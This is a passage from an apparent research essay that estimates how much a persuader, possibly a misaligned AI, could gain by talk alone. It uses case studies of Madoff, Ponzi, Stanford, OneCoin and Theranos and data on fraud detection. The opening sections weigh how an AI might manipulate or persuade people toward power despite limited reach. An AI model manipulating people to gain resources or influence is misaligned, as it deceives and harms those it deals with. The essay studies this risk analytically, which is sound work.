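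The post's author also points out that cults of personality depend on distribution. Dictators have posters on every street corner and Steve Jobs had his keynote speeches, but an AI that its developers keep confined has neither. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats persuasion as two steps, because a voter has to receive a message before accepting it. A brilliant message that persuades 5% of those who hear it but reaches only 2% of the public wins over 0.1% of the public. A dull message that persuades 1% of those who hear it but reaches half the public wins over 0.5%.

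This is a good objection to stories about a confined AI that talks its way to power, but a weaker one to worries about systems that hundreds of millions of people already use. The post concedes that an AI will probably have access to many people if present trends continue, and says that restricting this access would prevent the AI from using them. But having many users does not by itself give an AI an audience for its political views, because someone who opens a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet has not agreed to hear them.

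Human persuaders also often give people something in return. The post's author notes that a car salesman can offer a ride in a nice car, and an employer can offer money and status. If most persuasion works like this, an AI without money or a body is at a disadvantage. People might do a great deal for an AI that could give them excellent advice or run a company better than any human, but that would be trade rather than persuasion alone.

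Persuasion may also be unreliable. *Reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots* expresses doubt that a misaligned AI would find it easy to manipulate people reliably, though it calls for more research on the long-term influence of AI companions. How much reliability matters depends on the plan. If an AI has to persuade five particular people and has an independent 50% chance with each, it succeeds about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). But if any five people out of a thousand will do, it can fail with 995 of them and still succeed.

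### The factual questions in dispute

Much of the disagreement comes down to six questions of fact.

- How much did the swindlers take? A lower bound has to be a sum that people really handed over, and it is smaller still if one subtracts what they got back.
- Did force or institutions do the work? To the extent that they did, the record shows less about talk than it seems to.
- How many people can a persuader win, and for how long? nostalgebraist's doubt implies that better persuaders would keep winning the same minority. The opposite view needs different approaches to win different people, and needs them to stay won.
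- How likely is exposure? A fraud that lasts for decades can pay for a great deal, while one that a suspicious bank clerk ends in its second month cannot. An AI might hide better than a human swindler, or it might leave a written record of every lie.
- Do the gains turn into power? A man can steal billions without commanding a single soldier, and a thousand devoted followers in a jungle do not control a country.
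- Do human limits bind an AI? An AI would not get tired as a human speaker does, but its listeners would have no more money or attention to give.

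## How much money a trusted swindler can take: Madoff and the arithmetic of Ponzi schemes

Madoff's fraud is a good first case for estimating how much swindlers took, because a court-appointed trustee has been counting the money since December 2008. The sum people usually quote is more than three times what his clients lost. Even the smaller sum is hard to attribute to persuasion alone, since Madoff also had a respected firm, a network of paid recruiters and a regulator that kept failing to catch him.

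### What Madoff sold

Madoff ran two businesses inside one firm, Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities. One was a real and well-regarded market maker, which stood ready to buy shares from other traders and sell shares to them, and was early to adopt computerised trading. Madoff sat on industry committees and became chairman of the Nasdaq stock market. The other business, the fraud, managed money for private clients. It began with friends, family and clients of his father-in-law. Some of the early clients grew very rich, and word spread to wealthy people and charities, especially in Jewish communities.

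Madoff told clients that he used a "split strike conversion" strategy. According to the Justice Department's charges (2009), he promised to invest their money in 35 to 50 of the stocks in the S&P 100, an index of large American companies. He also claimed to trade options on the index to limit the risk. If the index stands at 100, for example, a fund can buy the right to sell at 95, which limits its loss to about 5, and cover the cost by selling someone else the right to buy at 105, which limits its gain to about 5. Honest funds do this, but it removes only the largest gains and losses, so an honest fund would still have had plenty of bad months. Madoff's clients saw hardly any, and their statements showed returns of roughly 10% a year whatever the market did.

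Madoff was clever to offer a steady 10% return, which charities and pension funds could believe from a former chairman of Nasdaq. A promise to double their money in 90 days would have attracted only people who could believe that. He also didn't advertise and was known for turning people away, so the clients he accepted felt lucky and were slow to ask awkward questions.

Much of the money came through feeder funds, which collect money from investors and pass it to another manager. They usually charge one fee on assets and another on profits. If a fund sends Madoff a billion dollars, charges 1% of assets and 20% of profits, and he reports a 10% gain for the year, it earns 30 million dollars for very little work. Madoff let the funds keep these fees and seemed to charge almost nothing himself, which might have made them wonder why. Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst who spent years trying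 to expose him, told a Senate hearing in September 2009 that he had counted 339 funds and 59 management companies in the network, in some 40 countries (Senate Banking Committee, *Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Failure*, 2010). Individuals also recruited clients for Madoff. The Madoff Trustee (2026) lists a settlement with a brokerage, Cohmad Securities, whose owners had received fees for referrals.

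None of the trading took place. In his statement to the court, which CBS News printed, Madoff admitted that for many years he had put clients' money into an account at Chase Manhattan Bank and paid withdrawals out of it. Clients received false account statements, which Madoff needed staff to produce. The staff chose trades after the event, when they already knew the prices, so they could report steady profits. The Justice Department says that one employee, Annette Bongiorno, asked clients to send back old statements so that she could alter them, often by adding backdated trades. Another, JoAnn Crupi, watched the bank account every day and helped prepare false documents for regulators and outside auditors. Prosecutors said that a programmer, George Perez, developed and maintained software that let the fraud grow. According to Fortune (2016), fifteen people pleaded guilty or lost at trial in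 connection with Madoff and his firm.

### The stated balance, the net loss and the money returned

The famous 65 billion dollars is the stated balance, the total on clients' last statements, for November 2008. More precisely, it was about 64.8 billion dollars in some 4,800 accounts. People still call this total the victims' losses. For example, Chief Investment Officer's *Madoff Victim Fund Makes Final Payout* puts the losses at 64 billion.

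Suppose Anna pays Madoff 100,000 dollars and takes out 30,000 over the years, and her last statement shows 220,000. Her net loss is 70,000, and the other 150,000 on her statement is profit Madoff made up. Her neighbour Ben also paid in 100,000, but he started earlier and has taken out 180,000. He is 80,000 ahead, which came from people like Anna, but he feels robbed of the 90,000 his statement still shows.

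Irving Picard, the trustee, bases claims on how much cash each client put in and took out, so he would pay Anna and not Ben. Using the final statements instead would have divided the remaining money according to profits Madoff had invented. Some clients still wanted Picard to use the statements, and they had a point, because they had paid tax on those profits and planned retirements around them. A federal appeals court sided with Picard in 2011, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2012 (Madoff Trustee, 2025). The net loss is also the right figure for measuring persuasion, because typing $650 billion on the statements would not have made Madoff more persuasive.

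Estimates of the net loss range from about 17 to 20 billion dollars. Fortune gives 17 billion or more, a Bloomberg report in InvestmentNews' *Madoff victims get early holiday gift with $1.1M checks* (2016) gives 17.5 billion, and Picard, in *A Message from SIPA Trustee Irving H. Picard*, gives about 20 billion. The lower figures apparently leave out customers who never filed a claim.

Most of this money has since come back. By 21 August 2026 the trustee had recovered, or reached agreements to recover, 15.485 billion dollars. *17 Years of Groundbreaking Work*, a page by his law firm, BakerHostetler, puts the amount distributed at about 15.377 billion, including advances from the Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC), which protects customers of failed brokers. After seventeen distributions, customers had received 72.848% of their allowed claims, plus advances of up to 500,000 dollars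 per claim, according to SIPC (2026). The separate Madoff Victim Fund used money forfeited to the government and mainly helped people who had invested indirectly. The Justice Department says the fund paid over 4.3 billion dollars to more than 40,000 victims, who have recovered 93.71% of their losses. Together the trustee and the fund have paid out about 19.7 billion dollars, close to the whole net loss, though some victims recovered a larger share of their losses than others.

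The recoveries show where the money went, though they don't reduce the amount Madoff took. The largest payment, 7.2 billion dollars, came from the estate of Jeffry Picower, an investor who had withdrawn billions more than he put in. His widow agreed to give up the money in 2010. The trustee also made a group of investors around the businessman Saul Katz give up 162 million dollars, to recoup six years of fictitious profits. So the money Madoff's clients lost mostly went to other clients who withdrew more than they had invested, and he never had anything like 17 billion dollars to spend. A human or machine that used a Ponzi scheme to gain resources would have the same problem. In a sample of 376 American schemes that regulators pursued between 1988 and 2012, the promoter typically kept about 13% of the money.

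### Sixteen years of warnings

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, could have stopped Madoff in 1992. Its Inspector General investigated why it had not, and gave his findings to the Senate in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009). Between June 1992 and December 2008, the SEC received six substantial complaints and knew of two sceptical press articles. It carried out three examinations and two investigations, but never confirmed with an independent third party that Madoff was trading.

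The 1992 complaint concerned an associate of Madoff's who offered "special" customers investments that he called 100% safe. The SEC suspected a Ponzi scheme and learned that Madoff handled all the money. It made sure the associate's customers got their money back, but apparently never considered that Madoff might have repaid them with money from other clients. The repayment therefore looked like evidence that Madoff was honest. The examiners also wanted records from the Depository Trust Company, the central record-keeper for American shares, but got them from Madoff. Kotz thinks a direct request to the company would very probably have exposed the fraud.

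Markopolos wrote to the SEC in 2000, 2001 and 2005. His 2005 submission, "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", listed about 30 red flags and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely". He argued that Madoff's returns were impossibly consistent and that Madoff claimed to trade an unrealistic volume of options. In 2004, SEC examiners had found emails in which employees of another firm discussed the same options problem. The employees reasoned that Madoff could not be trading the options on an exchange, because the volume there was too small, or privately, because they could not imagine who would take the other side. The examiners who read the emails noted a suspicion that he might not be trading at all.

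Two SEC offices then examined Madoff at the same time, and one of them learned about the other from Madoff. Both looked mainly for front-running, or trading ahead of other people's orders. One team drafted a letter asking for independent trading data but never sent it, on the grounds that the data would take too long to review. An official on the other examination checked with the institution that Madoff claimed cleared his trades, and it replied that his account showed no activity for the period in question. The official did not follow up and, according to the examiners, did not tell them about the reply.

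The investigation that followed Markopolos's last complaint went much the same way. The staff asked about Madoff's options positions on a particular date, heard that he had none, and went no further. Madoff had expected to be caught when investigators asked him in May 2006 which account he used to clear trades. "I thought it was the end game, over," he said, as Lincoln Daily News reports.

Madoff's manner probably helped him here. The same news report says he dropped the names of senior SEC officials, and one examiner found him "charming" except when he was angry. The Washington Times (2009) quotes Kotz as saying that many people "just didn't believe Madoff could be running a Ponzi scheme." But the people he charmed were inexperienced. Markopolos said that the SEC promoted examiners for the number of examinations they finished, not for the frauds they caught, and that its staff were "not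 capable of finding ice cream at a Dairy Queen". Madoff's talk worked much less well on people who did the sums. Many private firms that looked at the same red flags decided not to invest, even though they had no power to demand documents.

The failed examinations also brought Madoff new clients. When investors hesitated, he told them that the SEC had examined him. Kotz found that this reassured them, so each complaint that led nowhere made the fraud easier to sell.

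Madoff's fraud collapsed before anyone caught him. The financial crisis of 2008 left investors looking for cash, and by early December clients had asked him for about 7 billion dollars that he did not have. These requests came to only about 11% of the stated balance, but they were enough to end the fraud. He confessed to his sons on 10 December, and the FBI arrested him the next day.

### Why a Ponzi scheme runs out of money

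Madoff might have lasted longer without the 2008 financial crisis, but not forever. Clients base their withdrawals on the balances in their statements, and the invented profits keep those balances growing whether or not anyone new joins.

A small model makes this precise. Let B be the stated balance and C the cash in the bank, both starting at zero. Each year investors deposit 1 unit, the swindler credits them with 10% on their existing balances, and they withdraw 8% of those balances. He invests nothing and steals nothing for himself. Then:

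- next year's B = 1.02B + 1
- next year's C = C + 1 − 0.08B

The cash grows as long as yearly withdrawals, which are 8% of B, are less than the 1 unit of deposits, so B must be below 12.5. After 12 years B has reached 13.4, and the cash peaks at about 6.4 units. From then on withdrawals exceed deposits by a little more each year. After 22 years the bank account holds 0.8 units, while the statements show 27.3. In the 23rd year investors deposit 1 unit and ask for about 2.2, and the swindler cannot pay them.

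The model also explains why the stated balance is so much larger than the net loss. Suppose that each year's unit comes from a new investor. Each investor needs 12 years of withdrawals to get his own money back, and after that he is withdrawing other people's. At the end of year 22, the newer investors have lost about 6.4 units in total, the older ones are 5.5 units ahead, and 0.8 units remain in the bank. The stated balance is more than four times the net loss, even though the swindler has taken nothing for himself. In Madoff's case, the stated balance was between three and four times the net loss. A trustee in the model could repay every loser in full by taking back the older investors' 5.5 units and adding the 0.8 (the figures are rounded), which is more or less what Picard has been trying to do.

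Changing the assumptions moves the date of the collapse.

| Assumption changed | Highest cash | Year in which cash runs out | Stated balance at the end of the year before |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 6.4 | 23 | 27.3 |
| Withdrawals are 12% from the start | 4.9 | 20 | 15.9 |
| Withdrawals rise to 16% after year 12 | 6.4 | 18 | 14.3 |
| Withdrawals rise to 16% after year 20 | 6.4 | 21 | 24.3 |
| Withdrawals are 4% from the start | 9.6 | 29 | 68.5 |
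| Deposits grow by 5% a year | 10.3 | 29 | 72.6 |

A rise in withdrawals does more damage the later it comes. If investors double their withdrawals just after the cash has peaked, the scheme survives for another five years. If they do so after year 20, when the scheme has 2.8 units in the bank but its statements show 24.3, it fails within a year. Madoff was in a similar position in 2008. Patient investors delay the collapse but make the shortfall much larger, because the scheme keeps adding invented profit to the money they leave in their accounts.

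The mathematician Marc Artzrouni, in *The mathematics of Ponzi schemes* (2009), works out the general case. He writes the change in the fund's cash S over time as

dS/dt = rₙS + s(t) − W(t),

where rₙ is the interest that the money really earns, s(t) is the flow of new deposits and W(t) is the flow of withdrawals. Investors withdraw a constant share of what they believe they own, so W depends on the promised return and not on the real one. When deposits grow more slowly than the promised return, a Ponzi scheme collapses. The exception is what Artzrouni calls a "philanthropic" scheme, whose manager puts in so much of his own money that the fund stays solvent at his expense. When deposits grow faster than the promised return, the fund can stay solvent, provided that the sum it started with was not too large.

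In the worked example, deposits would have to grow by about 10% a year forever. After 50 years they would be 117 times their starting level, and after 100 years nearly 14,000 times. No population has that much money. This limits how long a scheme can keep growing, rather than how persuasive its promoter can be, and the same limit would apply to an AI running a Ponzi scheme.

Artzrouni fits his equation to Charles Ponzi, who gave the scheme its name. Ponzi was penniless in Boston in 1919 when he learned that he could buy international reply coupons (exchangeable for postage) in one country and, in theory, resell them at a profit in another. The trade was impractical, but he sold notes that promised to double investors' money in 90 days. Between 26 December 1919 and 26 July 1920 he took about 10 million dollars, including 200,000 on the last day. On Artzrouni's admittedly crude fit, deposits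 were doubling about every five weeks, fast enough to cover even the returns Ponzi had promised. If they had levelled off at 200,000 dollars a day, the fund would have run out of money about nine months later. Madoff promised much lower returns, so his scheme could last much longer with slower growth in deposits.

### Ponzi, Stanford, OneCoin and Madoff

Allen Stanford, a Texan, sold certificates of deposit from his bank in Antigua at unusually high interest rates. OneCoin, founded in 2014, sold a supposed digital currency through recruiters who earned commissions, so it was partly a pyramid scheme.

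| Fraud | Sum taken | Duration | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles Ponzi | About 10 million dollars, or some 160 million in today's money | 7 months, 1919–1920 | No firm count, but usually put in the tens of thousands |
| Allen Stanford | About 7 to 8 billion dollars | About 20 years, to 2009 | Roughly 18,000 to 30,000 |
| OneCoin | About 4 billion dollars | About 3 years from 2014 | About 3.5 million |
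| Bernard Madoff | 17 to 20 billion dollars in net losses | At least 16 years, to 2008 | More than 40,000, including those who invested through feeder funds |

The sums are measured in slightly different ways. Ponzi's is everything he collected, including money he paid back, and Stanford's probably includes some interest that his depositors never received. But the differences between the schemes are too large for this to explain. OneCoin took a little over 1,000 dollars from the average victim, and Madoff took more than 400,000. A promoter can therefore get billions from relatively few people who trust him deeply or from millions of people who each risk a little. The second way looks easier for software that can talk to millions of people at once, though OneCoin still paid human recruiters to find victims.

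Stanford's fraud is the weakest example of persuasion alone. He also helped keep his bank open by bribing Antigua's chief financial regulator, lending the government millions of dollars to pay salaries and pensions, and suing journalists who questioned his reputation.

These are also among the most extreme cases on record. In the sample of 376 American schemes mentioned above, the median scheme took $14.7 million and lasted 3.1 years. The net loss from Madoff's scheme was more than a thousand times larger. His standing, his feeder funds and his modest promises seem a likelier explanation for most of that gap than greater skill at talking, although a small advantage in skill can sometimes make a large difference in results.

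### How far Madoff passes the test

There is little sign that Madoff needed force or threats to get money from clients, but he relied heavily on real payments and other people's endorsements. His fraud therefore only partly meets the test for persuasion alone.

For decades, Madoff's clients got their money promptly when they asked for it. Each payment gave the client a reason to leave the rest in and to tell his friends. Madoff was paying with stolen money, so one could fairly argue that his earlier lies funded the later payments and that a scheme can build itself up this way. But later clients were responding to a record of actual payments, which someone with persuasion but no money could not have shown them.

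He had also earned some of his credibility honestly, by running a real market-making firm and serving as chairman of Nasdaq. When a senator asked how the SEC could have missed the fraud, its head of enforcement, Robert Khuzami, replied that Madoff had had "lots of indicia of legitimacy", among them his stature and the institutions that invested with him. He had won those institutions over and kept his record with the SEC clean partly by lying, so an advocate of the lower bound can say that he persuaded the people whose word then persuaded everyone else. But he could start that process because he already had a reputation on Wall Street, and most of the 40,000 victims probably never spoke to him. They dealt with a fund that earned fees for sending him their money.

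Persuasion was still necessary, since nobody would have invested if Madoff had told the truth. But he also had an established firm, real money for payouts and hundreds of funds collecting for him, and he took 17 to 20 billion dollars from his losing clients before a financial crisis stopped him. A lower bound based on his case should include those circumstances, because the case does not show how much he could have taken by talking alone.

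Charles Ponzi's first 90 days come closer to showing how much persuasion alone can extract. He had no money or standing, and he had been in and out of prison. Nobody who invested then could have seen him repay a 90-day note, so they were relying largely on his story. Artzrouni's fitted curve implies that Ponzi took about 800,000 dollars in that period, or 8% of his total, but the curve rests on only a couple of figures, and the true share may well have been lower. The other 92% came after investors could see people being paid. The 800,000 dollars, about 13 million today, is the better lower bound for someone who starts with nothing but talk.

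## How frauds are found out: Theranos and the evidence on detection

Elizabeth Holmes was 19 when she founded Theranos in 2003, and she had none of the standing that Madoff brought to his fraud. Ten years later she had a national pharmacy chain as a partner and two former secretaries of state on her board. Her case bears on whether a persuader can acquire borrowed credibility by talking. Her fraud was also exposed in a more common way than Madoff's, by former employees who told outsiders what they had seen.

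### What Holmes claimed and what the device could do

Laboratories normally test blood drawn from a vein, but Holmes said that Theranos could run fast, accurate and cheap tests on a few drops from a pricked finger. According to Judge Jacqueline Nguyen's opinion in *USA v. Holmes* (2025), which upheld Holmes's conviction on appeal, Theranos developed 300 tests for small samples, but only twelve ever ran on the Edison, the only device of its own that it used on patients. It ran others on other manufacturers' machines, some of which it had modified. Employees testified that the Edison kept failing quality checks. They told Holmes and Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, the company's president and for years her partner, who dismissed their worries or blamed something other than the device.

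Theranos staged fake demonstrations for important visitors, including investors. Staff took a visitor's blood and left him in a room with a Theranos device that seemed to be testing it. The device was actually running a "null protocol", which did not test the blood, while staff secretly ran some of the samples on other companies' machines. A careful investor should ask to see the machine work, but at Theranos doing so made him more confident in something false.

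Theranos's finances also fell far short of what it told investors. The company had no revenue in 2012 or 2013, and by November 2013 it had 15 million dollars left and was spending up to 2 million a week. Yet one investor, Brian Grossman, testified that Holmes and Balwani had told him of 200 million dollars in revenue from the Department of Defense. The armed forces had explored using the Edison in combat but never put it into the field, according to James Mattis, a retired general who sat on Theranos's board. Another investor, Lisa Peterson, received documents projecting a profit of 230 million dollars by the end of 2015. Theranos reported a total income of about 1.9 million to the tax authorities for that year.

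The SEC said in *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud* (2018) that Theranos raised more than 700 million dollars by fraud. Duffy and Gold (2026) report in *Elizabeth Holmes asks President Donald Trump to let her out of prison early* that the company raised 945 million in total and that its valuation peaked at 9 billion. The valuation is a poor measure of persuasion, like Madoff's stated balance, because nobody ever paid 9 billion dollars for Theranos. If a fund buys 1% of a company for 90 million, the company is valued at 9 billion, although only 90 million has changed hands. The 452 million dollars that the trial judge ordered Holmes and Balwani to repay is a stricter figure than any of these. About 397 million of it was for twelve investors, and the rest was for Walgreens and Safeway, two retailers that had worked with Theranos.

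### How Holmes borrowed her credibility

Holmes forged her first important endorsement. Theranos had begun studies with several drug companies in 2008 and 2009, but the partnerships soon went wrong. A Pfizer representative testified that Theranos had answered his technical questions evasively and that the two companies did no meaningful business after 2008. Holmes nevertheless put the logos of Pfizer, GlaxoSmithKline and Schering-Plough on reports that praised her device. In emails to Walgreens, the pharmacy chain, she described the reports as the companies' independent validation of the device.

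Walgreens became a partner in 2010 and began offering Theranos tests in its shops in 2013. The forged reports were probably not its only reason for partnering. John Carreyrou, the Wall Street Journal reporter who exposed Theranos, says in *Bad Blood* (2018) that Walgreens hired a laboratory consultant, but Theranos refused to let the consultant see its laboratory. Walgreens went ahead anyway, partly because its executives feared that a rival would get the deal. Investors could then see a Theranos counter in a real pharmacy. Holmes and Balwani told them that the partnership was growing, when Walgreens was cutting the number of shops it planned to include, in part because so many customers were still having blood drawn from a vein.

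The board worked in a similar way. George Shultz, a former secretary of state, joined in 2011 and helped bring in others, including Henry Kissinger. The members were eminent, but most knew little about blood tests. They also had limited power over Holmes, who held a majority of the votes until 2018, when she gave up that majority to settle with the SEC.

Investors differed in how much they checked. The largest were rich families and individuals, including the Waltons, who invested about 150 million dollars, and the media owner Rupert Murdoch, who invested about 125 million. Peterson, who managed money for the DeVos family, which invested 100 million, testified that she had been careful not to go behind Holmes's back to Walgreens, because investors who checked too much might lose their invitation to invest. Madoff's clients were slow to ask questions for much the same reason. Grossman's hedge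 fund, which specialised in health care, asked many more questions, but it received false answers and invested 96 million.

Google's venture fund decided against investing after a simpler check. Bill Maris, who ran the fund, said in 2015 that a member of his team had taken the test at Walgreens, and that it was then not hard to see that something might be wrong. As with Madoff, people who tested the claim themselves did better than those who relied on the company or its friends.

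The forged reports, like a forged bank letter, count as persuasion alone. The partnership with Walgreens was a real endorsement, but Holmes obtained it partly with those reports. Her case therefore shows, as Madoff's could not, that a person can build up borrowed credibility largely by lying, one reference at a time. However, Holmes started with a place at Stanford, a professor there who backed her, and a family friend who invested early. It also took her about ten years, and at each step she had to find somebody respectable who would not check.

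### How the employees got the truth out

Tyler Shultz, George Shultz's grandson, worked in the Theranos laboratory. According to Carreyrou, Tyler wrote to Holmes in 2014 to complain about the reliability of the tests, received an insulting reply from Balwani, and resigned. His colleague Erika Cheung left at about the same time, and Adam Rosendorff, the laboratory's director, left later that year. George Shultz took Holmes's side against his grandson.

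All three former employees spoke to Carreyrou in 2015, after a pathologist who wrote a sceptical blog gave him the first tip. They took a risk, because Theranos had made its staff sign confidentiality agreements and employed the law firm of David Boies, one of the best-known litigators in the country. Two of the firm's lawyers confronted Tyler Shultz at his grandfather's house. He refused to sign what they wanted, and his parents spent more than 400,000 dollars on his legal costs. Cheung was staying at an address she thought nobody knew when she received a letter there threatening to sue her. The lawyers also threatened the Journal. Holmes asked Murdoch, whose company owned the newspaper, to stop the story, but he declined even though he stood to lose his investment in Theranos.

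These threats helped Holmes keep the fraud going, though nobody had threatened the investors into paying. A persuader without expensive lawyers might have been exposed sooner.

The Journal published Carreyrou's first article in October 2015. It revealed that Theranos was using competitors' machines for at least some of its tests (Fortune, 2018). The month before, Cheung had written to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees blood laboratories. The agency's inspectors came unannounced that autumn and concluded that failings in the laboratory put patients in "immediate jeopardy".

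Proficiency testing is an important check that compares a laboratory's results on a set of samples with reliable ones. Theranos had passed it by using the wrong machines. Mark Pandori, another laboratory director, testified that Theranos ran these samples on other companies' machines but ran patients' samples on its own. When it ran the same tests on both kinds of machine, the results differed a good deal. After the inspection, Theranos reviewed its records for 2014 and 2015, found a possible effect on patients in every test it had reported from the Edison, and cancelled all those results.

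The SEC's examiners had accepted records from Madoff himself. The CMS inspectors did better because they looked at the laboratory directly and because a former employee had told them in a letter what was wrong with it.

Prosecutors charged Holmes and Balwani in 2018, and the company closed that year. Holmes's jury found her guilty of conspiring to defraud investors and of defrauding three of them. It acquitted her of the charges concerning patients and could not agree on those concerning three earlier investors. A separate jury convicted Balwani on every count. The judge sentenced Holmes to 135 months in prison and Balwani to 155.

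The appeals court upheld the convictions, sentences and repayment order in February 2025 and refused to rehear the case that December. Holmes has since asked President Trump to shorten her sentence. According to The Daily Beast's *Elizabeth Holmes Gets Shock Early Prison Release After Trump Plea*, the request was still pending in September 2026, when ABC News reported that she would move to a halfway house in Texas in August 2027. Even if Trump grants the request, she will still owe the money, as Voreacos (2026) notes in *Elizabeth Holmes asks Trump to shorten prison sentence for Theranos fraud*.

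### Who reveals corporate fraud

Theranos might be an unusual case, so it helps to look at many frauds. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied large American companies whose shareholders had sued them for fraud between 1996 and 2004. They started with 2,171 lawsuits and kept the 501 against domestic companies with at least 750 million dollars in assets. They then removed cases that judges had dismissed, cases that settled for less than 3 million dollars, and others that looked frivolous or irrelevant, which left 216. Almost all such cases settle without a verdict, so these are alleged frauds.

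For each case, the researchers read about 800 news articles to find out who started the chain of events that exposed the fraud. Sometimes this was not the person who became famous for exposing it. For Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, they credit the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee the press called the whistleblower.

Business Ethics (2010) reports that 64 of the 216 frauds came out through the companies' internal governance and 152 through other people, with no single group dominating.

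| Who revealed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---:|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) | 15% |
| Analysts | 14% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
| SEC | 7% |
| Clients or competitors | 5% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |

These shares add up to 100% without the 64 internal cases, so they appear to be shares of the 152. Employees would then account for about 26 frauds. Their true share may be higher because, as Dyck and colleagues point out, an employee may have secretly tipped off the person who got the credit.

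The SEC and the auditors, whose job is to find fraud, together uncovered only about a sixth of these cases. Dyck and colleagues think this is partly because employees and industry regulators come across the evidence in their ordinary work, while a shareholder or an SEC lawyer has to go looking for it. Journalists matter more in big cases. When the researchers weighted each fraud by its fines and settlements, the press's share rose to 24%.

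Money also affects whether employees report fraud. Under an American law, someone who reveals a fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. Such frauds are common in health care, where employees revealed 41% of the cases, compared with 14% in other industries. Employees elsewhere have less to gain and often risk losing their jobs. Of the whistleblowers who gave their names, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly.

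These results suggest that a swindler's risk of exposure depends heavily on how many people see the truth in the course of their work. If each of them independently has a 1% chance of speaking out in a given year, the chance that at least one does so that year is 14% with 15 people and 95% with 300. Real employees don't act independently, since one resignation can encourage another, and Madoff's few accomplices had worked for him for years and were guilty themselves. But the difference in numbers may help explain why his staff kept quiet for so long and Holmes's did not.

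### How long detected frauds last

*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases in which people defrauded the organisations they worked for. ACFE members investigated the cases in 143 countries and territories between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as the next most common method. More than half of the tips came from employees, and almost a third from customers and suppliers.

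The median fraud lasted 12 months and cost 104,000 dollars. The average cost was 1.46 million dollars because a few frauds were enormous. Frauds by three or more people had a median cost of 324,000 dollars, compared with 55,000 dollars for frauds by one person, so accomplices are useful even though they may reveal the fraud.

About a third of the frauds lasted less than six months and only 5% lasted more than five years, according to Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*. The median loss was $40,000 for the short frauds and $1.12 million for the long ones. If half of the surviving frauds came to light each year, 29% would end within six months and 3% would last beyond five years, which is close to the reported figures. So among fraudsters who are eventually caught, one who has survived for three years does not seem to be much safer in the fourth.

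An employee who sends his employer false invoices is rather different from Madoff or Holmes. In the sample of 376 American Ponzi schemes, the median scheme lasted 3.1 years. If those schemes ended at a steady rate, about one in five would end each year, and a third would last at least five years. About 3% would last at least sixteen years, as Madoff's did, which would make his run lucky but plausible.

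### How much fraud nobody finds

All these figures come from detected frauds. Undetected frauds can't be counted directly, but Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, found a way to estimate how many there are.

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited about a fifth of large American companies, including Enron. When Enron's fraud came out in late 2001, Andersen collapsed and its clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to look for anything Andersen had missed. Journalists and short sellers were also watching these companies. Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, counting frauds that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003.

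Suppose people found fraud at 6% of the former Andersen clients and at 2% of the other companies. If both groups had been equally dishonest, and the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among the Andersen clients, then 6% of the other companies were committing fraud as well. People had found only a third of it. In general,

detection rate = share found at other companies ÷ share found at former Andersen clients.

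The researchers estimate this rate at 33%, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. They also estimate that 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

The calculation assumes that Andersen's other clients were no more dishonest than other companies, even though Andersen had approved Enron's accounts. Before 2001 they had been no more likely than other companies to commit detected fraud, and in 2004–2006, when the extra scrutiny had faded, the two groups again showed no statistically significant difference. If Andersen's clients had been unusually dishonest, the estimated detection rate would be too low. The calculation also assumes that the new auditors caught every fraud, which probably makes the estimate too high, because any frauds they missed would lower the true rate.

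A more serious weakness is that the rate depends on which cases one counts. It was 52% for cases in which the SEC took action over a company's accounts, but 29% for frauds that auditors exposed, of which there were only 21. The rate also covers only false statements by large public companies, and there is no good reason to expect the same rate for cults or Ponzi schemes.

### The selection effect in known cases

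If investigators find one fraud in three, then 100 known frauds imply 300 in all. Whether the hidden ones are bigger or last longer than the known ones depends on which frauds investigators miss.

Suppose that half of the 300 frauds are short, lasting one year and taking 1 million dollars each, and half are long, lasting ten years and taking 20 million dollars each. The true averages are then 5.5 years and 10.5 million dollars. Investigators find 100 frauds in every row of the table, but the mix of short and long ones differs.

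| Frauds that investigators find | Short | Long | Average duration of known frauds | Average sum taken in known frauds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Both kinds equally often | 50 | 50 | 5.5 years | 10.5 million |
| Mostly short ones | 90 | 10 | 1.9 years | 2.9 million |
| Mostly long ones | 20 | 80 | 8.2 years | 16.2 million |

If frauds are detected by chance, the known cases give the right averages but undercount frauds. If the best swindlers are better at avoiding detection, the known cases make fraud look briefer and smaller than it is, as in the second row. If long frauds give people more chances to notice them, the known cases make fraud look longer and larger than it is, as in the third row.

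Some evidence supports the third possibility. When Dyck and colleagues repeated their comparison on smaller companies, the detection rate for securities fraud fell from 47% to 29%, probably because lawyers have less to gain from suing a small company. The press's larger share in big cases also fits. But according to *Fraud Power Laws*, the largest 20% of detected misstatements of company income make up 92% of the total amount misstated, so missing even one or two very large cases could make the known total much too low.

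Whether a fraud is found out also depends on how it can end. A Ponzi scheme eventually runs out of money, but a company that exaggerates its technology can escape by making the technology work. If the Edison had become reliable by 2015, Holmes's investors might have grown rich, and few people would have asked who put the logos on the reports. Some admired founders may have told similar lies at the start and made their products work before anyone found out.

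Would-be swindlers whom everyone turned away are also missing from the known cases. Those cases therefore leave out many of the worst persuaders and perhaps some of the best, so we can't use them to estimate what share of attempts succeed.

Undiscovered frauds matter less for the largest sum on record. Discovering them could only raise that figure, so known cases still give a valid lower bound.

### How far exposure limits a persuader

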